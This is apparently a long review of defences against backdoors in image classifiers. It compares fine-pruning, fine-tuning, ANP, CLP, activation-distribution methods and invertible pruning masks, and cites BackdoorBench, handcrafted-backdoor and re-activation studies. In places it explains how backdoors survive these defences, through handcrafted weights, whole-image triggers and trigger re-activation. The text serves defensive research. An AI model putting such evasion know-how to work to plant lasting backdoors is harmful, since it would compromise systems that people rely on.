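The formula arbitrarily gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, but this hardly matters here. Under the original attack, fine-pruning has 0.2 points lower clean accuracy than fine-tuning, but it reduces attack success by 41.5 points more. A defender would have to value a point of clean accuracy more than 200 times as much as a point of attack success to prefer fine-tuning.

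For traffic signs, the same calculation gives −0.064 and 0.453 for fine-tuning, and 0.585 and 0.508 for fine-pruning, so fine-pruning is again better against both attacks. For faces, the two defences tie against the original attack, and fine-tuning scores 0.001 higher against the other. Liu and colleagues say that fine-pruning is always the best strategy, which is nearly true for the attacks they tried.

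Their claim that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the original attack is less reliable. It holds for traffic signs, where the original attack drives the defender's utility below zero, but in the speech network such an attacker would do better with the pruning-aware attack. This does not affect the defender's choice, because fine-pruning gives the defender higher utility than fine-tuning against both attacks.

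### Three networks and two attackers

All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU. Liu and colleagues say they cannot be sure the defence applies to other kinds of network, such as the recurrent ones then common in language processing. They also do not state how many clean inputs they used for fine-tuning. The number could matter a lot, since fine-tuning worked far better with 2,500 images than with 250 in the house-number experiment described earlier.

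A more serious problem is that the networks may have been unusually easy to repair. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020), the second of whom also co-wrote the original paper, argue that the separation between clean and backdoor neurons had been observed only in networks trained with a single set of hyper-parameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. They trained their own face-recognition network with a sunglasses trigger and different settings. Fine-pruning reduced attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%, even though the attacker had not prepared for pruning. The 0% reported for faces in 2018 therefore applied to one trained network, and a backdoor with the same trigger could survive almost intact in another.

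The utility matrix also makes the evidence about adaptive attackers look stronger than it is. The pruning-aware attacker prepared for a defender who only prunes, and the defender then added fine-tuning. These experiments didn't test a backdoor designed to survive both steps, so the matrix has no column for an attacker who expects fine-pruning.

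## How has fine-pruning fared against later attacks on image classifiers?

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a rival defence based on reconstructing triggers, reported one of the first outside tests of fine-pruning. It found that fine-pruning "drops model performance rapidly" on a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. The paper gives the test one sentence and no figures, and it doesn't say whether the network was fine-tuned after pruning, which is the step that restores lost accuracy on clean inputs.

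Their other results suggest that the loss of clean accuracy came from the order in which fine-pruning deletes neurons. Wang and colleagues also ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by their response to the reconstructed trigger. In all four of their networks trained on poisoned data, including the traffic-sign one, deleting at most 8% of the channels in this order cut attack success below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. The backdoor therefore depended on a few channels, but fine-pruning, which ranks channels by their activation on clean inputs, apparently deleted them only after deleting others that the network needed.

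Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning alone, with one pass through clean images, usually equal to 10% of the training data. Attack success stayed above 93% in the four poisoned networks but fell to 11% and 0% in two face-recognition networks backdoored by neuron hijacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that hijacking depends on a few specific neurons, which a little training on clean images can reset. But hijacking had also reduced these networks' accuracy on clean images, which was about 71% before fine-tuning and 79.5% after it. This left more room for improvement, so fine-tuning would have changed their weights more.

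### Fine-pruning in BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is the widest comparison. Its 2024 edition, by Wu and colleagues, implements 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairs. The evaluation tests 16 of the defences against 12 of the attacks, on four datasets and four architectures. The poisoning ratio, the share of training images that carry the trigger, ranges from 0.1% to 10%. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning both use clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

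Wu, Chen and colleagues' *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, a supplement to the 2022 edition, gives exact figures for an earlier set of runs. These runs use both steps of fine-pruning, deleting neurons until clean accuracy has dropped by a tenth of its value and then fine-tuning for up to 100 epochs on the same 5% of clean data. The table gives attack success in per cent for a version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

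| Attack | Trigger | No defence, 5% poisoned | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | No defence, 10% poisoned | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small white square | 88.7 | 4.5 | 17.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 57.1 |
| Blended | Faint second image over the whole photograph | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.3 |
| Label-consistent | Patch, with training labels left correct | 99.5 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 11.3 | 0.4 |
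| SIG | Wave pattern, with training labels left correct | 97.1 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 2.4 | 26.2 |
| Low-frequency | Smooth pattern over the whole photograph | 98.0 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 78.4 | 99.0 |
| SSBA | Hidden text, encoded differently in each image | 94.9 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Input-aware | Pattern generated for each image | 90.2 | 89.3 | 52.7 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 85.5 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.1 |

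The loss of clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported does not recur in these 16 cases. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while fine-tuning alone lowered it by up to 1.4. There were two exceptions on other architectures, both with the warping trigger, where clean accuracy fell from 72% to 25% on EfficientNet-B3 and from 78% to 25% on MobileNetV3-Large. The pruning limit should have prevented losses that large, so either the limit failed in those runs or the fine-tuning afterwards went wrong.

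With 10% of the training data poisoned, fine-tuning alone left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning in 27 of the supplement's 40 cases, which cover eight attacks on each of five convolutional architectures. On VGG-19, an older architecture, fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning alone against all eight attacks and left success rates between 73% and 99.9%.

This reverses the 2018 result, and it's odd, because even if pruning dormant neurons is useless, it shouldn't protect a backdoor from the fine-tuning that follows. With the blended trigger on VGG-19, fine-pruning left the network's behaviour almost unchanged. Clean accuracy went from 90.17% to 90.07% and attack success from 99.12% to 99.11%, whereas fine-tuning alone brought them down to 88.76% and 94.37%. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning step in fine-pruning was gentler than the stand-alone version. The supplement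 lists the same number of epochs for both but gives no learning rate for either. If the step was gentler, many of these results reflect one implementation more than the method itself.

### When the attack fails but the answer is still wrong

In the other 13 cases, fine-pruning left a lower attack success rate than fine-tuning. Most of these results look worse in light of the labels that the models gave the triggered images instead of the attacker's target.

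BackdoorBench reports "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their correct class. At 10% poisoning, fine-pruning cut the label-consistent attack's success rate from 99.9% to 0.4%, but robust accuracy afterwards was only 13%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 11% and raised robust accuracy to 60%. Against the input-aware attack, fine-pruning cut attack success to nearly zero, but robust accuracy was 45%, compared with 91% for fine-tuning. The pruned networks rarely chose the attacker's label, but the trigger still caused many misclassifications.

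In 10 of the 13 wins, fewer triggered images also received their correct label after fine-pruning than after fine-tuning. The three exceptions were all on EfficientNet-B3, with attacks that had worked on fewer than 25% of images before any defence.

How a benchmark scores a defence therefore affects which one comes out ahead. Wu and colleagues use two summary scores in the 2024 edition:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{C}}) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, -\Delta_{\text{R}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{C}}) + 1}{2}$$

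Here $\Delta$ is the value before the defence minus the value after it, for attack success (ASR), clean accuracy (C) and robust accuracy (R). DER and RIR both run from 0 to 1. Against the label-consistent attack at 10% poisoning, fine-pruning has a higher DER than fine-tuning (0.997 against 0.943) but a clearly lower RIR (0.566 against 0.798). RIR matters to a defender who wants the network to classify triggered images correctly, rather than merely to avoid the attacker's chosen label.

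Recovering the correct label also gets harder as the number of classes grows. Across all defences in the 2024 evaluation, the share of triggered images that received neither the target label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

### Why more poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove

Wu and colleagues found that, under fine-tuning and fine-pruning, attack success generally rose with the share of poisoned images and then, unexpectedly, fell sharply as the share increased further.

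The rise occurs mainly because the network often fails to learn the backdoor at low poisoning ratios. Without any defence, the white square worked on 1% of images when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, on 50% at a ratio of 0.5%, and on 75% at a ratio of 1%. A low success rate after fine-pruning at the lowest ratios therefore does not show that the defence worked.

To explain the fall, Wu and colleagues looked at the label-consistent attack. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored network classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning, but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that a network that already fits its clean images barely changes during fine-tuning, while one that still makes mistakes on them changes a lot, which weakens the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues proposed the same mechanism for the small gradients they measured, and it is also consistent with the results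 for the hijacked face networks.

In this attack, though, the mistakes arise because the attacker puts triggers only on images of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so poisoning 10% of its 50,000 images uses up the whole class and leaves the network no clean example of it. Before any defence, clean accuracy was 93.3% at 5% poisoning and 84.6% at 10%, and the lower figure is roughly what one would expect from a network that cannot recognise one class in ten. Fine-tuning then supplies the missing clean examples. The wave-pattern attack also poisons only the target class and shows the same drop in clean accuracy. Anyone who checked these two networks' accuracy class by class would probably have rejected them, so the large improvements in the table are not very reassuring.

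Room to learn isn't always enough for fine-tuning to remove a backdoor either. Against the input-aware attack at 5% poisoning, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 91.5% to 93.1% but left attack success at 89%. Fine-pruning did worse against the white square as poisoning increased, leaving attack success of 17.5% at the lower ratio and 57.1% at the higher one. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments behind the trend with five random seeds and found little variation for most defences, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

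### Backdoors in neurons that clean images use

The blended and low-frequency triggers survive both steps of fine-pruning. After fine-pruning with 2,500 clean images, each still had a success rate of about 98% or more on ResNet-18 at both poisoning ratios. On DenseNet-161 and VGG-19, the rates were 92% to 99% at 10% poisoning.

The supplement does not show which neurons these backdoors use. But if pruning stopped only when the network began to lose accuracy, it had already removed the neurons that clean images don't need, so a backdoor that still works must use the ones that remain. Both triggers cover the whole photograph, so they may well activate the same features as ordinary image content. Nothing in the results suggests that the attackers had planned for pruning. The blended attack dates from 2017, before fine-pruning existed, and the 2024 evaluation still identifies it as a strong test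 for most defences.

Whether fine-pruning works can also depend on the network's architecture. On MobileNetV3-Large, it cut the success rate of the blended attack from 98.8% to 1.5% and that of the low-frequency attack from 96.6% to 0.6%. These were again partial repairs, because robust accuracy afterwards was only 20% and 13% respectively. On the same architecture, the white square's success rate went from 93.4% to 94.0%. Knowing the type of trigger is therefore not enough for a defender to tell whether fine-pruning will work.

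### Triggers that vary with the input

Attacks with variable triggers are mostly designed to evade defences that search for one fixed pattern. Fine-pruning does not search for one, so it can work regardless of what the trigger looks like, as long as the trigger relies on neurons that clean images barely activate.

The ResNet-18 results partly support this. At 10% poisoning, fine-pruning nearly eliminated the input-aware and warping attacks, but the fixed white square still worked on more than half of the images. At 5%, fine-pruning beat fine-tuning alone by 37 points against the input-aware attack, the clearest sign in the table that pruning helped. The hidden-text attack, SSBA, still succeeded more than 83% of the time at both ratios. Whether a trigger varies is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-pruning can remove it.

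Fine-pruning was also less effective on VGG-19 at 10% poisoning, where it left the three attacks with success rates of 90%, 87% and 73%.

### Weights set by hand

All of these attacks insert the backdoor through training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) considered an attacker who edits a trained network's weights directly. Such an attacker can keep the backdoor out of the filters that are dormant on clean images. They can also make clean images produce almost no gradient on the altered weights, so there is no longer a reason to expect fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

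They tested only the pruning step of fine-pruning. They ranked filters in the last convolutional layer by activation on the clean test set and deleted them until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The table gives the remaining attack success rate (%) for a convolutional network on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoor from poisoned data | Handcrafted backdoor |
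|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 69 | 96 |
| SVHN, random pattern | 80 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, square | 95 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 93 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 96 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 98 | 81 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning cannot defeat handcrafted backdoors. Handcrafting made the backdoor harder to prune on SVHN, but somewhat easier to prune on CIFAR-10, where pruning barely affected the backdoors in ordinary poisoned networks. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence that pruning alone is a weak defence than that handcrafted backdoors are especially resilient.

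In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned unpruned networks for five epochs on the entire clean test set (10,000 images for CIFAR-10). Handcrafted backdoors in the same convolutional networks kept success rates of 88% to 98%, and backdoors inserted by poisoning kept 82% to 97%. Handcrafted backdoors therefore survived pruning and fine-tuning separately, but Hong and colleagues did not report applying both in sequence to one network. The combination might do better, as it did for speech in 2018.

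Hong and colleagues say that fine-tuning always succeeds if it runs long enough, because it then amounts to training from scratch. That doesn't follow if the weights the backdoor depends on receive no gradient, which their own attack is designed to ensure. They also believe that no defence can remove every backdoor, since an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, and they compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program. This is an argument by analogy rather than a proof, but it fits fine-pruning well, because the rule for choosing neurons is public and easy to anticipate.

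### Are these tests fair to fine-pruning?

Tests that prune a network without fine-tuning it understate how well fine-pruning works. An attack that survives pruning alone achieves no more than the pruning-aware attack of 2018. To show that an attack resists fine-pruning, its designers need to fine-tune the pruned network and report how many clean images they used. Of the tests described here, only BackdoorBench clearly does both.

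BackdoorBench has a different weakness, which is that it does not tune settings for each attack and architecture. Wu and colleagues took values from the original papers where they could, or chose values that reproduced published results in one experimental setup, and then used them everywhere. They argue that a real defender has no rule for finding better values, and that sensitivity to settings is a fault in a defence. This is reasonable, since a defender without triggered images cannot tune for low attack success. But a defender can measure clean accuracy, and would not have accepted a repaired network whose accuracy had dropped from 78% to 25%.

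A defender could also raise the learning rate or fine-tune for longer until clean accuracy starts to fall. In most of these runs, fine-pruning left almost all of the allowed accuracy loss unused. The benchmark therefore fairly represents fine-pruning with default settings but probably understates how well it could work for a careful user. The 2018 tests probably overstate its effectiveness, as the later face-recognition result of Veldanda and Garg suggests.

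### Conditions for success and failure

On convolutional image classifiers, fine-pruning is most likely to lower attack success when part of the backdoor lies in channels that clean images barely use and the fine-tuning is strong enough to change the rest. It also helps if the network still makes many mistakes on clean images, because those mistakes supply the gradients for fine-tuning. The tests of input-aware and warping attacks on ResNet-18, which used 2,500 clean images and a heavily poisoned training set, came closest to meeting these conditions.

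Fine-pruning tends to fail when the network already fits its clean data and the trigger works through features that ordinary images also have. In practice, a defender can observe only the first of these conditions. With the same 2,500 images, the blended and low-frequency backdoors survived almost intact on three of the five architectures. These experiments did not test the full procedure on handcrafted weights, but the results for pruning and fine-tuning separately are discouraging. High clean accuracy after fine-pruning does not show that the backdoor is gone, because the networks that kept their backdoors also kept their accuracy.

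## Are dormant neurons the right ones to prune?

Fine-pruning relies on backdoors sitting in dormant neurons, but the blended backdoors that survive it do not fit this expectation. Other researchers have since used different criteria to choose which neurons to prune, and their experiments give some evidence about where backdoors sit.

### Peak activation

A channel's activation map has one number for each position in the image, and an average hides how those numbers are spread. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, compared three ways of summarising a map $A$:

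$$\|A\|_1 = \sum_{i,j} |A_{ij}|, \qquad \|A\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}, \qquad \|A\|_\infty = \max_{i,j} |A_{ij}|$$

After ReLU, the L1 norm of a neuron's activation map is its average activation multiplied by the number of positions, so it is fine-pruning's measure on a different scale. The L∞ norm is the map's peak activation. A 6 × 6 map with a 30 in one position and zeros elsewhere has an average of only 0.83 but a peak of 30.

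The network was an AlexNet trained on German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. In the last convolutional layer, the trigger increased the largest values of all three measures. It increased the peak most, as one would expect from a small trigger that covers only a few positions. Xu and colleagues therefore deleted the neurons with the highest peaks, which is almost the reverse of fine-pruning's order. They started from a threshold of about 32, the highest activation on clean images, and gradually lowered it. At a threshold of 7, attack success had fallen from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. At 6, attack success was 43.0%, but clean accuracy had fallen to 91.4%.

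The method uses clean images and a trigger reconstructed with the technique of Wang and colleagues, but the paper does not specify which images' peaks determine what to delete. It also doesn't compare the method with fine-pruning. The peak seems a weak guide to which neurons to prune compared with the ranking by Wang and colleagues, which nearly eliminated a backdoor on the same dataset, though in a different network.

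### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) first tested networks without using any triggers. They changed each neuron's weights and bias by a limited percentage, choosing the most harmful changes, as *BAN* later did. A backdoored network made more errors than a clean one under changes of the same size, and most of its errors were predictions of the target label.

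In the second version of the toy layer, clean images raise C to at most 3, so E, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - 5)$, outputs 0. If changes of up to 40% are allowed, C can rise to 4.2, and E becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.4 \times 4.2 - 0.6 \times 5) = 2.88$. With its outgoing weight of 3, E then adds 8.6 points to the target's logit, more than the correct class's lead of 8. The test therefore detects a backdoor that pruning by dormancy missed.

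Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes its weights, and solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[ \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n} L\big((m + \delta) \odot w,\, (1 + \xi) \odot b\big) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by its own number. The inner maximum finds the most harmful changes $\delta$ and $\xi$. The outer minimum finds a mask that keeps the network accurate both with and without these changes. Wu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\epsilon$ to 0.4, and deleted neurons whose mask value ended below 0.2. They needed only 500 clean images because the mask has one value for each of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons, far fewer than the network's 11 million weights.

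Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, ANP left an average attack success rate of 1.2%, compared with 21.3% for fine-pruning with the same images. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points with ANP and 2.0 with fine-pruning. The difference in attack success was largest for the blended trigger, at 0.5% with ANP and 65.4% with fine-pruning.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the choice of sign. Part of ANP's advantage may come from searching every layer, whereas fine-pruning searches only the last convolutional one. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to 0.4% by deleting two neurons in the second layer, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.0%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.5%.

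Sensitivity is an imperfect sign too. When Wu and Wang searched for harmful changes using ten steps instead of one, with the same $\epsilon$, attack success for the blended trigger rose from 0.5% to 31%. They explain that too many neurons then looked suspicious for the method to pick out the right ones. The defender also still has to decide how much to prune. In its reimplementation of ANP, *TARE* (2026) prunes as far as it can without losing more than two points of clean accuracy, much like fine-pruning's stopping rule.

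### A bound that needs no data

A trigger changes the input a little and some channels a lot. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for channels whose weights make such large reactions possible. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the weights give an upper bound:

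$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\| \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \|W^{(i)}\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the first factor. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) deletes a channel if this factor exceeds the layer's mean by more than $u$ standard deviations, with $u$ usually 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

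Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a backdoored ResNet-18 by measuring how much the known trigger changed each channel. The changes correlated strongly with the bound, and most of the few channels with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. The bound does not depend on how active a channel is on clean images.

CLP took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it left an average attack success rate of 2.8% and clean accuracy of 93.4%. Fine-pruning with 500 images left an attack success rate of 39.3% and clean accuracy of 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success was 1.9% after CLP and 47.2% after fine-pruning with 1,000 images. Fine-pruning's 93% attack success rate against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 is doubtful, because it appears in the paper's table, but according to the paper's text, fine-pruning did best against that attack.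 If the text is right, fine-pruning's average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 would be about 26%, still much worse than CLP's.

A defender with no clean images also cannot check whether $u$ was a good choice. Values between 3 and 4 generally worked well, but the best value for VGG-16, an older architecture, was about 9. The rule is also public, and a backdoor does not have to use unusually large weights, so an attacker who expects CLP could try to avoid them.

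### The distribution before ReLU

After ReLU, two dormant neurons look identical even if their totals on clean images are −0.1 and −20. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) examine these totals, which they call pre-activations, in *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They found that the moments of a backdoor neuron's pre-activations (such as the mean and variance) differ clearly between clean and triggered inputs.

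One of their criteria is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares a neuron's distribution on clean samples with a hypothetical one built from poisoned statistics. For two normal distributions, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

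If both standard deviations are 1, a neuron whose mean is the same in both distributions scores 0, and one whose means differ by 4 scores 8. The score is the same whether the clean mean is −3 or 3, so the criterion can flag a busy neuron as easily as a dormant one. The defender does not need the trigger if the network uses batch normalisation, a common step that stores each channel's mean and variance from training. If the training data were poisoned, the stored values were computed partly from triggered images.

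Other work supports the underlying observation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger shifts activations in a consistent direction in a backdoored network but barely shifts them in a clean one. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in ResNet-18 networks and found that the neurons responsible for the backdoor had much higher activations on the triggered images, though neurons need not be dormant on clean images to show such a rise.

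### A mask and its inverse

The methods above, like fine-pruning, try to separate backdoor neurons from the rest. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, allow most channels to serve both purposes. Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, determines which side it belongs to, and the second, $s$, determines whether it is shared. They define a mask $a'$ and an inverse mask $\bar a'$:

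$$a' = g(a - \tfrac12) + s\, g(\tfrac12 - a), \qquad \bar a' = g(\tfrac12 - a) + s\, g(a - \tfrac12), \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20z}}$$

If $s$ is 1, both masks equal 1 and keep the channel. If $s$ is 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other deletes it, and which one keeps it depends on whether $a$ is above or below one half.

The defender first trains the mask on clean images so that the network still works under the mask but fails under its inverse. The defender then searches for small changes to those images that mislead both the full network and the inverse-masked one. These changes tend to rely on the backdoor, because the inverse mask has removed channels needed for clean images. The defender next adjusts the mask until the pruned network classifies the changed images correctly, and repeats the last two steps.

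Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning ratio. The table gives medians in per cent. "Accuracy lost" is the fraction of the original clean accuracy that the defence removed. "Recovery gap" is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered images after the defence to clean accuracy before it. Lower is better in every row. FT-SAM is the improved fine-tuning method from the 2023 paper by Zhu, Wei and colleagues.

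| Clean images per class | Measure | Fine-pruning | ANP | Invertible mask | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success | 29.5 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Accuracy lost | 3.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
| 2 | Recovery gap | 66.5 | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 |
| 10 | Attack success | 6.0 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Accuracy lost | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | Recovery gap | 56.1 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
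| 100 | Attack success | 12.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | Accuracy lost | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | Recovery gap | 36.7 | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 |

The invertible mask beats fine-pruning on attack success and recovery at every amount of data, but it reduces clean accuracy more. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM is better on all three measures without deleting anything.

### How much do the comparisons say about dormancy?

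In this larger test, fine-pruning left lower median attack success than ANP, the reverse of Wu and Wang's result. It also beat four other pruning methods published between 2022 and 2024. This advantage may not come from pruning dormant neurons, because fine-pruning also fine-tunes the network and ANP does not. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning alone often did better than fine-pruning, which suggests that fine-tuning accounts for much of fine-pruning's success.

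Implementations also differ a great deal. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images, the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 65% in Wu and Wang's ResNet-18 and 3% in the CLP paper's. In BackdoorBench, which used five times as many images and a variant of the same architecture, it was about 99%. ANP's average attack success rate was 1.2% when its designers tested it and 18.2% in the CLP paper, over a slightly different set of attacks. Differences this large make it risky to attribute a method's advantage to its pruning criterion. A cleaner test would rank the same layer's channels by each criterion, delete equal numbers of them and skip fine-tuning.

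In direct measurements, strong reactions to the trigger are often concentrated in a few channels, which fits the original idea of dedicated backdoor neurons. But those channels can also be active on clean images, and the ones that matter most to the backdoor may be in an earlier layer than the one fine-pruning searches. Low average activation is therefore a reasonable sign that a channel is safe to delete, since the network hardly uses it on clean images, but a much weaker sign that it carries the backdoor.

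*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) describes a way to suppress a network's ordinary abilities while keeping almost all of its backdoor, and reports tests on ten image attacks and six text attacks. The two functions can be separated to that extent, but they may still share neurons, because one channel can carry both signals at different strengths, as C does in the toy layer.

### Suppressing a backdoor or deleting it

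All these comparisons measure a defence by how often the original trigger still works. In the toy layer, fine-tuning could reduce attack success to zero by weakening C's response to the trigger. But E and its connection to the target label would still be intact, so anything that pushed C above 5 would activate the backdoor again. Deleting E would prevent this by removing the backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure what remains after a defence. They compared the activations of backdoor-related neurons on triggered images in the backdoored network (A), the defended one (D) and a clean one (C), and averaged over the $N$ layers:

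$$\text{backdoor existence coefficient} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

where $S$ is a measure of similarity. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. Among the six defences tested, some networks in which the original trigger almost never worked still had high scores. Part of the score may reflect shared ancestry, though. A defended network starts from the backdoored network's weights and can keep many of its ordinary features too, while a clean network trained separately has no reason to use the same channels for the same features.

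Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether an attacker could regain control by adjusting the trigger slightly. On CIFAR-10, four of the defences had reduced the average attack success rate to between 2% and 7%. An attacker with full knowledge of the defended network raised that rate back to between 85% and 96%.

Those figures are less alarming when compared with the control. The same procedure succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks that had never had a backdoor and 94% of the time on defended ones. For an attacker who could only send queries, the rates were 57% on clean networks and 60% on defended ones. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects how easily small changes to an image can fool any such network. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the fully informed attacker succeeded on 40% of images with clean networks and 71% with defended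 ones. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) calls the general worry "superficial safety".

Fine-pruning was not among the six defences, and its two steps probably affect a backdoor differently. Pruning permanently removes whatever the deleted channels did, but fine-tuning may only suppress what is left. Even pruning alone does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. When Dunnett and colleagues ran a re-activation test on German traffic signs, attack success returned to an average of 60% for their invertible mask, which only prunes, 61% for FT-SAM, and 40% for SAU, which trains the network to resist misleading changes to its inputs. They give no figures for clean networks, so it is unclear how much of this comes from the backdoor. A 0% attack success rate after fine-pruning, like the one reported for faces in 2018, shows only that the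 original trigger has stopped working.

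## How does ABS find suspicious neurons?

Fine-pruning uses only the activations that clean images produce. ABS sets a neuron's activation to values that clean images may never produce, runs the rest of the network, and records how each class's logit changes. In the second version of the toy layer, setting C to 9 would expose the backdoor, no matter which clean image the test starts from.

This search yields a short list of candidate neurons, which ABS then checks by trying to reconstruct a trigger for each one.

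### A ridge across the whole space

Liu and colleagues at Purdue base the search on two observations. The first is that a successful backdoor leaves at least one compromised neuron, which pushes inputs of any class towards the target label when its activation is in a certain range. A poisoned training set usually contains the same images with and without the trigger, under different labels, so training turns the trigger into a strong feature of the target class, most likely represented by one or more inner neurons.

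Liu and colleagues report that a single neuron was enough to reveal the backdoor in every backdoored model they studied, although this argument alone does not show that one is enough.

The other observation is that the neuron's effect persists whatever else the input contains. Images of an ordinary class occupy scattered local regions of the input space, because most images close to a picture of a car are also pictures of cars. But a backdoor has to work on any image, so the region that the network assigns to the target label must cut across the entire space. Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the space of activations in an inner layer.

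The ABS paper gives the example of a layer with two neurons, α and β, in a network that distinguishes airplanes from cars. The logit for "car" can be plotted as height on a map whose coordinates are the two activations. In a clean network, the car region is a hill, high only for certain combinations of α and β. The backdoored network also has a sharp ridge where α is around 70, running across the map for every value of β.

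For a clean airplane image, α is 20, β is 0 and the car logit is 0.1. Raising α to 70 while keeping β at 0 reaches the ridge, where the logit is 1.2 and the network classifies the image as a car. Changing only β is a move parallel to the ridge that never reaches it, so β does not look suspicious.

A walk in the α direction can start from any clean image, because every such walk crosses a ridge that spans the whole map. ABS uses several images because a walk can also cross an ordinary hill. A walk from a different image, with a different value of β, will probably miss the hill but will still cross the ridge. One clean image per class is therefore enough in principle to tell the two apart.

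The step from inputs to activations is less certain than the picture suggests, because a real trigger may change β as well as α. The attacker only needs the ridge to exist at the combinations of α and β that triggered images produce. ABS varies α but holds β at its value for a clean image, so it might miss the ridge if the backdoor also depends on a change in β.

### The neuron stimulation function

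For a neuron α in some layer, ABS runs a clean image through the network, keeps every other neuron in that layer at its activation for that image, replaces α's activation with a variable $x$, and computes the remaining layers. The logit of class $i$ is then a function of $x$ alone, $Z_i(x)$, which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function. A network with ten classes has ten such functions for each neuron and each image.

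Their derivation uses a small ReLU network. The layer of α and β feeds two neurons, γ and θ, which in turn feed a neuron κ. If β has the activation $v_\beta$ for the chosen image, then

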